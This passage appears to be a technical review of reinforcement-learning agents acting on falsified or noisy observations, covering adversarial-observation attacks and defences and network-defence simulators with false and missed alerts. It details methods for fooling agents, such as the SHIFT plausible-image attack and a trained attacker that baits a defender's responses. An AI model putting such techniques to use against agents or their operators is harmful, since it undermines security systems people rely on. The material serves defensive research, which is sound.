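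A policy trained on observations that are sometimes wrong learns which action worked best on average after each observation, without calculating how reliable its detector is. That average depends on how often the observation was wrong during training. If errors are random and equally common in training and in use, the policy can learn the right amount of caution. But a policy that is no longer being trained keeps acting on the old averages even if the error rates change. An adversary can do more harm by choosing the errors that lead to the worst actions.

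Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, compared random errors with errors chosen by an attacker on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns points for running. A policy trained on accurate readings scored 10,985. Random errors of limited size cut the score to 6,411, and attacker-chosen errors within the same limit cut it to −51. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), a constant error of 0.1 in the sensor reading of one joint angle left a simulated four-legged robot unable to walk, although a version that kept learning during use recovered.

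### When the false-positive rate changes

Suppose 5% of hosts are compromised and a detector catches 90% of them. Isolating a host costs 1 unit and ignoring a compromised one costs 5. If an agent isolates every host with an alert, the average cost per host is

0.05 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.95 × f × 1 = 0.07 + 0.95 × f

where f is the false-positive rate. The terms on the left are the costs of isolating compromised hosts, missing compromised hosts and isolating healthy ones.

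| False-positive rate | Share of alerts that are real | Cost per host if the agent isolates on every alert | Cost per host if it never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 14% | 0.36 | 0.25 |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, taking no action on a host with an alert leads to an average loss of 2.4 units, so a policy trained under these conditions learns to isolate the host. At 30%, the average loss from taking no action is only 0.68 units, which is less than the loss from isolation. But the policy still isolates the host because its observation, an alert, is the same. Once the false-positive rate passes about 19%, the organisation would be better off with no agent.

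Training on both rates doesn't necessarily solve this. If each rate applied in half of the training, 21% of alerts would be real, just above the 20% at which isolation becomes worthwhile. The policy would keep isolating hosts, and its loss in bad conditions would still be 0.36 per host. Training for the worse rate would produce a policy that never acts, which adds a loss of 0.13 per host whenever the detector works normally.

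An adversary with full control of the alerts could silence them on every compromised host and trigger them on every healthy one. A policy that isolates hosts when alerts fire would then have a loss of 1.20 per host. A policy that never acts would still have a loss of 0.25, because it ignores the alerts.

### A model of falsified observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, described this problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step runs as follows:

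1. The system is in a true state s.
2. The adversary picks a false observation ŝ from a permitted set B(s), which usually contains only states close to s.
3. The policy chooses an action based on ŝ.
4. The system moves to a new state that depends on the action and on the true state s.

The adversary selects whichever error most reduces the policy's total reward, whereas in the partially observable model of the previous section, each error had a fixed probability. The adversary does not change the system itself, so all the damage comes from the policy's own actions.

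Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. Let V(s) be the expected total reward from state s without an adversary, and V_adv(s) the expected total reward with the strongest one. Then

largest value of V(s) − V_adv(s) ≤ α × D

where D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted false observation can cause. They measure the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the policy switches with certainty from one action to another. The constant is

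α = 2 × (1 + γ / (1 − γ)²) × (largest reward or penalty in one step)

The bound shows that a policy is safe if false observations barely alter its actions, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800. Total rewards then can't differ by more than 200, so the bound adds information only if D is below about 1%.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a policy without memory may not be good enough. Without an adversary, some memoryless policy is best in every state and never needs to choose at random. With an adversary, there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state, and a policy that chooses at random can beat every policy that doesn't. If two states can produce the same false observation, a memoryless policy has to respond to both in the same way, even when they call for opposite actions. A policy with memory might be able to use earlier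 observations to tell them apart.

### Adding errors during training

The simplest remedy is to falsify some of the observations during training and leave the algorithm otherwise unchanged. Early versions used attacks to falsify them and often failed. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary policy scored 3,168 without an attack and 734 under the strongest attack. After training with attacks on half of the steps, the scores were 174 and 42, so the policy had barely learned to hop.

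*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that errors compound over a run. Training against attacks that are too strong can make the task impossible to learn, while training against attacks that are too weak gives little protection. Random noise can also interfere with learning. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that even mild observation noise does far more harm during training than when it appears only afterwards, and reports consistent results on simulated robots.

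The amount and timing of the errors used in training matter. Nakanishi and colleagues found that training entirely on falsified observations ruined the performance of one of their methods on Ant, a four-legged robot with many sensors, while an equal mix of true and falsified observations generally worked well. Another option is to start with small errors and increase them as the policy improves.

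### Penalising sudden changes of action

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy follows from their bound. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ordinary loss + κ × sum over s of (largest change in action over all ŝ in B(s))

In smoothness regularisation, the algorithm takes each state in the training data, searches the permitted set for the false observation that changes the action most, and adjusts the network to make that change smaller. The search can miss the worst case, so another version calculates an upper limit on the change and reduces that limit instead. The number κ sets the weight of stability relative to reward.

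The original results were much better than those from training with attacks. The table shows results for the version that searches for the worst observation. In the two Atari games, Pong and BankHeist, the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its brightness range.

| Task | Ordinary policy, normal score | Ordinary policy, under attack | With smoothness, normal score | With smoothness, under attack |
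|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,245 | 1,006 |
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Humanoid, a simulated walking figure | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

On Hopper, the attack still removed 60% of the score. One weakness of the penalty is that it applies to each step separately. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The wide bridge is safer in fog, but penalizing sudden changes of action doesn't lead the agent to choose it. To choose it, the agent has to consider the total reward over the whole journey.

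### Learned adversaries and worst-case values

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trained the adversary as well as the policy. When the policy is frozen, finding its strongest adversary is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary sees the true state, chooses the false observation the policy receives, and gets the negative of the policy's reward. The method, called ATLA, alternates between training the adversary and training the policy, keeping the other frozen each time. The adversary can learn to cause errors whose harm appears only many steps later.

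Training an adversary alongside the policy roughly doubles the amount of simulation. Searching for false observations also becomes harder as the number of sensors grows, so a variant called PA-ATLA first picks a bad action and then looks for an observation that would make the policy take it. Nakanishi and colleagues' method, VALT, needs no separate reinforcement-learning process for the adversary. The adversary's gain equals the policy's loss, so the policy's own estimates of future reward can be used to identify which false observations would hurt it most.

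WocaR-RL, a method from 2022, estimates the worst case directly. Reinforcement-learning algorithms often train a network Q(s, a) to predict the total reward after taking action a in state s. WocaR-RL trains an additional network, Q_worst, towards the target

reward + γ × (lowest Q_worst in the next state, over the actions an adversary could provoke)

It then favours actions with high worst-case values and applies the smoothness penalty most strongly in states where a wrong action would do the most harm.

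Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, get a similar estimate without another network. Their method, Advis, calculates how far false observations could lower the probability of each good action in a recorded run, or raise that of each bad one. It weights the run by the worst-case probability of its actions divided by their actual probability. If an adversary could reduce a good action's probability from 0.8 to 0.4, that step has a weight of 0.5. Weights multiply across steps, so ten such steps give a weight of about 0.001, and the estimate then depends on a few unusual runs. To limit this, Advis uses short stretches of each run and gradually strengthens the attack.

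### What memory adds

A recurrent network carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next, which could let a policy count alerts. In the worked example, the detector would raise about nine alerts among 100 hosts at a false-positive rate of 5%, and about 33 at a rate of 30%. The policy could isolate hosts at the lower rate, with a loss of about 0.12 per host, and leave them connected at the higher rate, with a loss of about 0.25. It would learn to do this only if training included both rates. An attacker who knew the rule could also trigger enough false alerts to stop the policy from isolating hosts.

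Experiments suggest that memory helps most when information is missing. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) found that memory gave little advantage when the policy could observe a simulated patient fully, and a much larger one when part of the patient's state was hidden and the readings were noisy. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), a robot had to defend a goal in air hockey while its view of the puck cut out. The policy without memory did worse as the blackouts grew longer. A policy with a standard recurrent memory still saved 93% of shots after a blackout of 0.4 seconds, even with small errors in the puck's position.

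A policy's memory can also preserve false information. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) found that one observation unlike anything in training could be disastrous and could change a recurrent policy's actions long afterwards. A forged alert could have a similar effect on a security agent with memory. Correcting the agent's current observation would not remove the false information already in its memory.

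### Estimating the true state

An agent can instead keep an explicit list of the states that might be true. Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng developed a method of this kind called belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. It starts with every possible state and repeats three steps:

1. Remove the states from which the adversary could not have produced the current observation.
2. For each action, find the lowest Q value among the remaining states, and choose the action for which this lowest value is highest.
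3. Replace the remaining states with all the states that the chosen action could lead to from them.

Unlike the beliefs in the previous section, this list has no probabilities. A state is either possible or ruled out.

In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested which part of the method protects the agent. Their agent had to find gold and avoid a bomb on a 25-cell grid, while an adversary could report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The agent lost 1 point for each step, up to a limit of 1,000 steps. They trained each policy 500 times with different random starting points.

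| Training | Rule for choosing actions in use | Score without an attack | Average score against attackers trained on this combination | Lowest score, averaged over the 500 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Trust the observation | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Worst-case | Trust the observation | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Worst-case | Assume the worst possible state | −687 | −435 | −744 |

Worst-case training by itself gave no protection. The agent also had to assume the worst each time it acted, which takes more computation. This severely hurt performance when nobody was attacking, and 70% of those runs reached the 1,000-step limit. On average the agent still considered three or four cells possible, and if one of them was next to the bomb, it avoided moves that were actually safe.

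Caution lowered the score without an attack much less on a continuous version of the grid, where the adversary's errors were small compared with the map. The cautious agent scored 3.7 without an attack, and the ordinary one scored 4.1. Under an attack designed for each agent, the cautious agent scored 2 and the ordinary one −21. A version that assumed the worst but did not keep earlier observations scored −26, so the protection depended on using the history to rule out states.

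### The price in normal performance

Nakanishi and colleagues compared many of these methods under the same set of attacks. PPO and SAC are two standard learning algorithms, and "worst" is the lowest average score under any attack in the set.

| Method | HalfCheetah, normal | HalfCheetah, worst | Ant, normal | Ant, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,917 | −128 | 5,628 | −404 |
| PPO with smoothness | 5,613 | 2,839 | 5,543 | 3,196 |
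| PPO with smoothness and a learned adversary (ATLA) | 5,082 | 3,504 | 5,433 | 2,408 |
| PPO with worst-case values (WocaR-RL) | 4,388 | 1,566 | 5,501 | −637 |
| SAC | 10,985 | −51 | 6,583 | −1,953 |
| SAC with smoothness | 6,350 | 2,026 | 6,790 | 68 |
| SAC with smoothness and VALT | 6,027 | 4,647 | 6,332 | 1,487 |

VALT had the best worst-case score on HalfCheetah, but its normal score was 45% lower than SAC's. If every run is either normal or under the worst attack, VALT has the higher average only when attackers target more than about 51% of runs. An average may be the wrong measure when one bad run can shut down a hospital, but the figure shows how much normal performance an organisation might give up for protection it seldom needs.

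Robustness doesn't always lower the normal score this much. On Ant, adding smoothness to SAC slightly raised the normal score and raised the score under random noise from 996 to 6,117. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), a policy trained with RADIAL scored 1,342 on BankHeist with or without the tiny pixel changes. RADIAL minimises an upper limit on the loss under attack. But no method was best everywhere. Simple smoothness with PPO had the highest worst-case score on Ant, well ahead of VALT.

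These worst-case scores may also be too optimistic, because they depend on how well the researchers trained the attackers. Andam and colleagues found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one policy often produce a weak one against another. They therefore used 2,328 learned attackers per policy, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. In Venkatesh and colleagues' grid, the cautious agent's average score fell from −159 to −435 when attackers could see its list of possible states.

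### Believable false observations

These guarantees and scores apply only to the permitted set of errors. For images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel can change, which rarely alters what the picture shows. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes Korkmaz's 2023 finding that robust policies were still vulnerable to changes chosen without reference to the policy, such as rotating the image slightly.

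Sun, Liu and colleagues went further in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with an attack called SHIFT. They trained an image generator on normal runs to predict the next picture from the preceding ones. During an attack, they steer it towards pictures that lead the policy to choose a harmful action, while another network keeps the pictures realistic. One version removes important objects, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. Another shows the car a consistent but imaginary journey in which it has already passed the crossing.

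Policies trained for smoothness kept a perfect score of 21 in Pong under the pixel attack but fell to about −21, the lowest possible score, under SHIFT. Defences that reconstruct the true picture from earlier ones also failed. In the game Freeway, one of them scored 28 to 31 against pixel attacks but 11 against the imaginary journey. SHIFT assumes an attacker who knows the policy, its defences and the true state at every moment, which few real attackers would. Its success still shows that policies can pass the standard tests and remain easy to fool with false but plausible observations.

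### What carries over to alerts

A wrong security alert is more like the missing pedestrian than a slightly altered pixel. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), for example, gives its agents a 1 if a host shows suspicious activity and a 0 if it doesn't, so a false or missing alert changes that number by 1. A guarantee that covers changes of up to 0.15 protects the policy against an alert value of 0.15, which never occurs, but not against a flipped alert. Raising the limit to 1 would allow every combination of alerts, so only a policy that ignored all alerts would be sure to keep its actions unchanged.

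A more useful limit is the number of alerts that an adversary can flip. With 100 hosts and at most two flips, there are 5,051 possible observations for each true set of alerts, few enough for a computer to check all of them. Smoothness then favours policies that need several signals before they act. Suppose five independent sensors each detect 90% of compromises and have a false-positive rate of 5%. The table compares relying on one sensor with requiring alerts from at least three.

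| Rule for isolating a host | Compromised hosts isolated | Healthy hosts isolated | Compromised hosts isolated if the attacker silences one sensor | Healthy hosts isolated if the attacker triggers one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one sensor raises an alert | 90% | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| At least three of five raise alerts | 99% | 0.1% | 95% | 1.4% |

The improvement would be much smaller if the sensors shared signatures.

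Policies need separate training to handle missing sensors. *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (2024) points out that most research on faulty observations assumes the true state is close to the observed one, although a sensor can also drop out entirely. In *Admissable* (2026), Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues trained simulated robots for this case. They hid one reading throughout each training run and told the policy which one was missing. Every 5,000 steps, they measured the score with each reading hidden in turn, then more often hid the readings whose absence left the lowest scores. If hiding one reading left a score of 500 and hiding another left 5,000, the first would be hidden ten times as often.

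This gave better worst-case scores on all three robots than hiding readings at random. The difference was largest on Ant, which had 105 readings, so random selection hid the most important one in fewer than 1% of runs. The policy trained with random hiding failed badly when that reading was missing, even though every reading had been absent at some point during its training. An average over all sensors could mask such a weakness, so a security team should test its agent with each important sensor switched off. The study covers only one missing reading at a time, but an intruder may be able to disable several.

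Worst-case rules transfer less well to network defense. In the worked example, a host with an alert might be healthy or compromised. Isolating it causes a loss of 1 unit in either case, while leaving it alone could cause a loss of 5, so an agent that assumes the worst isolates it even if only one alert in a thousand is real. If the adversary can also suppress alerts, a host without one might be compromised too, so the agent isolates every host, and the loss of 1 unit per host is four times the loss from never acting. A defending agent needs probabilities, or at least a realistic limit on how many observations an attacker can falsify.

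Training with false and missing alerts is easier to transfer, because a simulator can add and remove alerts at any chosen rate. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) found that training with these errors at a rate of 1% made a policy disrupt a test network far less, though doing nothing still led to less harm against one type of attacker.

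## Cyber-defence experiments with false and missed alerts

Researchers train network-defence agents in simulators because a policy that learns by trial and error would cause many outages on a real network before it became useful. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, describes the task that most of these simulators share. A defender protects a network of hosts against an attacker with a fixed strategy, and some simulators add ordinary users. At each step, the defender receives a short list of numbers, often one bit per host that shows whether a detector has reported a compromise. It then chooses one action, such as scanning a host or restoring it to a clean state.

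The score has to penalise needless responses, or the best policy would be to shut everything down. In one typical scheme, the defender loses 2 points for a compromised host and 1 for restoring a host, and gains 0.1 for leaving the network alone. Restoring a healthy host therefore scores 1.1 points less than doing nothing. If a compromise would last n more steps and lose the defender 2 points in each, restoring is worthwhile when the probability of compromise is above 1.1 / (2 × n). The threshold is 55% for one step and 5.5% for ten, so the penalties largely determine how much evidence the agent learns to wait for.

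### Alerts in CybORG and the CAGE challenges

CybORG is a simulator built for a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. *The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024) describes the second, CAGE 2, which is the version researchers use most. Its 13 hosts are divided into user, enterprise and operational machines. The attacker starts on a user machine after a successful phishing email and tries to take an operational server offline. To advance, it has to scan a host, exploit one of the host's services and then gain administrator rights.

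The defender receives four bits for each host, which encode recent activity (none, a scan or an exploit) and the attacker's access (none, user, administrator or unknown). A monitoring action runs automatically at every step and collects whatever the system has flagged as malicious. The defender can also use a turn to analyse one host more closely.

A simulated user generates harmless activity that the defender can mistake for an attack. At each step, the user either does nothing or scans for other machines, as an intruder would, so the opportunities for false alarms depend on how often the user scans. Real false positives have many more causes, such as backups, software updates and coding agents. As Meijer notes, the competition's own evaluation omitted the simulated user, so an agent could score well without learning to tolerate harmless activity.

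The defender can also set up decoy services that only an attacker would use. The simulated user never touches them, so decoy alerts have a false-positive rate of zero. On a real network, something like the supercomputing centre's forgotten test scanner would trigger them.

A defender that misjudges an intruder's access chooses the wrong response. The "remove" action ends the intruder's access without taking the host out of service, but it always fails once the intruder has administrator rights. The "restore" action works with or without those rights, but it resets the whole host. A defender that doesn't notice an intruder gaining administrator rights wastes a turn on "remove", while one that overestimates the intruder's access resets a host needlessly.

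### A learned policy against a simple rule

Nyberg and Johnson (2023), in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, varied the detector's error rates. They modelled the network as an attack graph. Each node is a step an attacker might complete, such as guessing a password, and arrows lead from it to the steps it makes possible. Some steps require only one of the preceding steps, while others require all of them. Each step takes a random amount of time. Four steps are flags, which the attacker tries to capture.

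The defender can switch on defences that block particular attack steps and undo any compromise there, but can't switch them off. For each active defence, the defender loses 1 point at every time step, to represent disruption to users. There is a larger, one-time penalty for losing a flag.

At every time step, the simulated detector reports whether the attacker has completed each attack step, with a chosen false-positive rate and false-negative rate. Nyberg and Johnson picked five values between 0% and 100% for each rate and tested 15 combinations, leaving out those that merely swap the meanings of alert and silence. For each combination, they compared three defenders over 500 runs and repeated the experiment three times:

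- a policy trained by reinforcement learning at those error rates
- a "tripwire" rule that switches on a defence as soon as the detector reports a step it protects
- a defender that acts at random

Averaged over all the combinations, the learned policies scored −50 points, the tripwire rule −73 and random action −72, where 0 is the best possible score. The rule looks no better than random action partly because the average gives useless detectors as much weight as good ones. At a false-positive rate of 100%, for example, every step always shows an alert, so the rule switches on every defence it can.

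The rule's performance fell quickly as alerts were missed, but the learned policies continued to perform well. This is probably because a learned policy can respond to alerts elsewhere in the graph or switch on a defence without an alert, while the rule responds only to one particular alert. The learned policies scored higher than the rule in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the other two, at least half of the untouched steps raised alerts and the detector missed nothing, and the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

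Both the learned policies and the rule did worse as false positives rose. The attacker captured few flags against the learned policies at any error rate, so the policies' extra losses probably came from needless defences. In this simulator, one false alert can do lasting harm. At a false-positive rate of 12.5%, the rule would have an 82% chance (1 − 0.875^13) of switching on a defence guarding a given untouched step during a run of average length.

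Each policy faced the same error rates in testing as in training, so the experiment shows how well a policy can adapt to a known level of error, but not how it would perform if the detector deteriorated after deployment. Nyberg and Johnson suggest testing policies at other levels of noise.

The second is graph size. With both error rates at 10%, Nyberg and Johnson trained policies on graphs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 steps. The simple rule outperformed the trained policies on every graph larger than 20 steps, although its performance also fell. They used the same training settings for every size, so better tuning might narrow the gap. They also point out that their policies choose actions at random according to learned probabilities, which is risky when runs are long and defences are permanent. A policy with a 1% chance of switching on a needless defence at each step will do so in 12% of 13-step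 runs but 63% of 100-step runs. Always choosing the most probable action would avoid this.

### Missed alerts and falsified training data

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) uses a larger network of 100 nodes and 172 links. An attacker spreads from a few compromised nodes towards a critical server. The defender tries to keep as many nodes as possible connected to the server. It can isolate and repair a node, reconnect it, move the server or do nothing. In the harder of two versions, the best defence isolates five nodes in the right order and keeps 82 of the 100 connected.

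Han and colleagues set the detection rate at 90% and report that rates down to 75% had no obvious effect on the results, but they give no figures. This may be because the attacker has to compromise every node along a path, which gives the defender several chances to notice. If detections are independent, a detector that catches 75% of compromises misses two in a row about 6% of the time. The result may not hold for an intruder who can reach the server in one step or whose method the detector never recognises.

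In the main experiment, an adversary falsified the node states that the agent observed during training, marking some healthy nodes as compromised and some compromised nodes as healthy. The adversary didn't know the agent's policy, so it trained a substitute on the part of the network it could see and used it to find the false readings that would make the agent's best action look least attractive.

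In the strongest attack, the adversary could see 51 nodes but falsify the readings of only ten, with at most two false positives and two false negatives per step. Nearly all the agents trained on these readings then let the attacker take the critical server. Randomly chosen changes to the readings had not been effective.

As a remedy, Han and colleagues had the defender look for readings it could reverse to make its preferred action look best, and train on the corrected readings. This cut the share of agents that lost the server from almost 100% to below 30% on average, even when the defender misjudged the number of false readings. The method slowed training considerably. With no adversary present, most agents still learned the best defence.

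These agents learned from false data, which is a different problem from receiving false alerts after training. The closest real-world equivalent is a company retraining its agent on logs that an intruder can alter. Han and colleagues did not test how an agent trained on accurate data would respond to the same false readings once deployed.

### When attackers learn which alerts to exploit

In experiments reported in *Automated Cyber Defense Based on Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (Nguyen, 2025), false alerts helped the attacker hide. The network had five hosts, and the defender could set up decoys, block an internet address or do nothing. Nguyen trained the attacker and defender together, so each adapted to the other.

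In the noisy version, all the false alerts came from a detection rule for SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely. The rule fired on the test machines after three SSH connection attempts within ten seconds, which could mean an attack or a user whose connection kept failing. During training, attackers first tried many kinds of exploit and then concentrated on SSH, where the defender couldn't easily tell them from ordinary users. Training took 3 million steps to settle, compared with 400,000 when all alerts were accurate.

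Nguyen compared central and independent training. Both use a second network, the critic, which estimates how well a situation will turn out and guides the policy's learning. The critic receives information from both the attacker and the defender in central training, but only what its own side can observe in independent training. With either method, the trained policy uses only its own observations. The worst-case attacker listed in the table for each defender is the one that did best against it.

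| Defender | Attacker | Hosts compromised with accurate alerts | With false SSH alerts, simulated | With false SSH alerts, virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Centrally trained | Random | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Independently trained | Random | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| None | Trained | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Centrally trained | Worst case | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Independently trained | Worst case | 1 | 2 | 2 |

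Nguyen concludes that independent training copes better with noise, but the evidence is a difference of one host on one small network. Both the independently trained and the centrally trained defenders worked well against random attackers. When false alerts were present, however, the centrally trained defender lost as many hosts to its worst-case attacker as an undefended network lost to a trained attacker. Testing it only against random attackers would have greatly overstated its value.

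Nguyen also measured the precision of the response, which is the share of blocked addresses that belonged to the attacker. Precision was 100% throughout for the centrally trained defender, but fell to 98% for the independent one on virtual machines with false alerts. It doesn't measure how many users lost access or for how long, and a defender could keep it at 100% by blocking very few addresses.

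An attacker can also mislead a defender without any false alerts. Meijer trained a defender in CAGE 2 against the competition's two scripted attackers, then froze its policy and trained a new attacker against it. The new attacker could only take ordinary actions and learn from the results, without altering the defender's observations or seeing inside its policy.

| Attacker | Defender's average score | Runs in which the attacker gained administrator rights on the server | Runs in which the defender kept the server online |
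|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary users only | 0.0 | 0% | 100% |
| Scripted, explores the network | −27.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Scripted, takes the shortest path | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained against this defender | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The trained attacker learned to return to user machines and take them over again. This drew the defender's response to those machines while the attacker kept its access to a more important one. The alerts about the user machines were genuine, so a more accurate detector would not have helped. The defender needed to work out which of several real alerts mattered most.

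When Meijer extended the runs from 100 steps to 150, the defender kept the server online in only 49.4% of them. This result is for a single defender, and the attacker trained against it for 2 million steps. An outsider would need a copy of the product to do that, which a customer or a thief might have.

### How simulated errors differ from real ones

Many simulators give the defender information that no real tool provides, which participants in the workshop called "magic" observations. One example is a bit that shows whether a host is compromised. A real detector reports a suspicious login or file, and someone else has to decide whether the host is compromised. Adding random errors to such a bit does not make it more realistic. Nyberg and Johnson's detector, for example, monitors every step an attacker could take, whereas real networks have blind spots, such as the DigiCert computer with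 no sensor.

The timing of the errors also matters. In Nyberg and Johnson's model, the detector errs at random, independently at each step, so a false alert often disappears at the next step. In real systems, false positives tend to recur because their cause is still there, as with the shop that sold drop tables, where every sale set off the same alert.

Suppose a policy isolates a host only after three alerts in a row, and 10% of healthy hosts show a false alert at any moment. The share of healthy hosts that show false alerts on any three consecutive readings depends on how often a false alert repeats from one reading to the next.

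| Chance that a false alert repeats at the next reading | Healthy hosts with three false alerts in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 8.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

A simulator with independent errors would therefore make waiting for three alerts look up to 100 times safer than it is. The same figures apply to missed alerts. If a detector misses 10% of compromised hosts on each reading and its errors are independent, only 0.1% remain undetected after three readings. If it misses those hosts because it can't recognise the malware, all 10% remain undetected.

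Real errors also cluster across machines that share a faulty signature. An agent trained on independent errors might never have seen every host raise the same false alert at once, and could respond by isolating all of them. Nguyen's SSH rule is closer to real conditions because its errors have a common cause that attackers can exploit, but the experiment covers only that rule and only false positives. A more realistic test would also switch off sensors for long periods and make several detectors fail together.

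*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) shows that simulated time also introduces errors. If the attacker moves first in each step, it can compromise a host that the defender restores before the step ends, so neither the score nor the next observation records the compromise.

Agents also come to rely on the order of moves. Bates and colleagues tested this in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator with networks of 2 to 50 nodes. With their two best reward designs, the attacker compromised an average of 0.9 nodes when it always moved first, but 4.5 and 6.9 when the order varied. Varying the order sometimes gave the attacker two moves in a row, as a real attacker would have whenever an alert arrived late.

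Hicks and colleagues recommend building observations from the output of real monitoring tools, with realistic noise and delays. They cite Cyberwheel, a newer simulator that uses existing detection tools in this way. They also want simulated users to produce harmless anomalies, based on real logs where possible. Such users would be much better than ones that only scan or sleep, but the logs would have to cover rare events as well as ordinary days.

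### What the scores leave out

CAGE 2 combines damage from the attacker and disruption from the defender in a single score, so two different agents can get the same total. The defender loses 1 point for each restore and 10 each time the attacker disrupts the operational server. Bates and colleagues trained agents on this default scoring scheme and on three simpler ones, then counted what the agents did in 100-step runs against the scripted attacker that takes the shortest path.

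| Reward during training | Restores per run | Restores of enterprise hosts | Server disruptions per run | Average number of compromised hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default CAGE 2 scheme | 85.6 | 57.4 | 0.03 | 1.41 |
| +1 while the attacker is confined to the user machines and has compromised no other host | 66.3 | 3.0 | 0.28 | 1.29 |
| The same, and −1 when the attacker disrupts the server | 75.2 | 5.2 | 2.56 | 1.35 |
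| Only −1 when the attacker disrupts the server | 28.6 | 4.8 | 4.93 | 2.77 |

The agents trained on the default scheme restored a host in 86 of every 100 steps, despite the penalty. They averaged −0.99 points per step on the standard CAGE 2 score. The agents in the third row averaged nearly the same, −1.01, but let the attacker disrupt the server about 85 times as often. Anyone who compared only the scores would miss the constant restoring and the difference in how well the agents protected the server.

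Bates and colleagues prefer the simpler reward in the second row, partly because its agents restored fewer hosts and mostly left the enterprise machines alone. But those agents restored a host in two thirds of steps and allowed more server disruptions than the default agents. The counts don't separate restores of compromised hosts from restores of healthy ones, so it's unclear how much of the disruption caused by restores was needless.

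Their own measure, the number of compromised hosts, has a similar gap because it ignores disruption. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents with the two best reward designs restored a node in all 100 steps, while agents penalised for restoring did so in 81. Bates and colleagues classify constant restoring as optimal because it kept compromises to the minimum possible, but on a network of two machines it would leave users with very little service. When the defender moved first and could place decoys, agents with the simplest positive reward hardly restored anything, so the disruption a reward causes also depends on the other actions available.

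A heavier penalty can change this behaviour. An early version of Meijer's defender spent nearly half its turns restoring hosts, even where the attacker had no administrator rights. Meijer then raised the penalty for each restore from 1 point to 5. The final defender scored −23.4 against the shortest-path attacker, which at 5 points each allows fewer than five restores in 100 steps. Training and settings differed between the two studies, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference from the 86 restores that Bates and colleagues counted.

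Meijer's test with no attacker gives the most direct evidence on needless disruption. With only ordinary users on the network, every restore would have been a mistake, and the defender's average score of 0.0 over 1,000 runs means it made almost none. The score doesn't reflect needless removals or decoys, because they carry no penalty, and the defender can easily tolerate the simulated user's activity. Running every agent without an attacker, on realistic user activity, would be an easy addition to the standard evaluation.

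### Tests outside the simulator

A few groups have tested their agents on more realistic networks. Han and colleagues used an emulated network with OpenDaylight, a controller that companies also use on live networks, but they still simulated the detector's reports. Nguyen's setup was more realistic, with virtual machines, real attack tools, the intrusion detector Snort and a program that imitated ordinary users.

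With accurate alerts, Nguyen's results on the virtual machines matched the simulation. With false alerts, random attackers compromised 0.92 hosts on average across the two defenders, up from 0.70 in simulation. The share of exploits that hit decoys fell from about 37% to 29%. The agents still worked, but false alerts widened the gap between simulation and practice. The test network had only five hosts, all running the same operating system, which makes it much easier to defend than a company's network.

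Hicks and colleagues describe a British defence research programme that moved an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. The programme had some success, but the transfer took a lot of engineering.

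## Language-model agents that triage alerts and respond

The trained policies in the cyber-defence simulators receive a few numbers per host and choose from a fixed list of actions. A language model can read the alert itself, along with related log lines, emails and staff records. It is also much easier to deploy because it can start work without training on a particular network. However, its errors depend on how it interprets text, including text that an intruder wrote.

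### From alert to action

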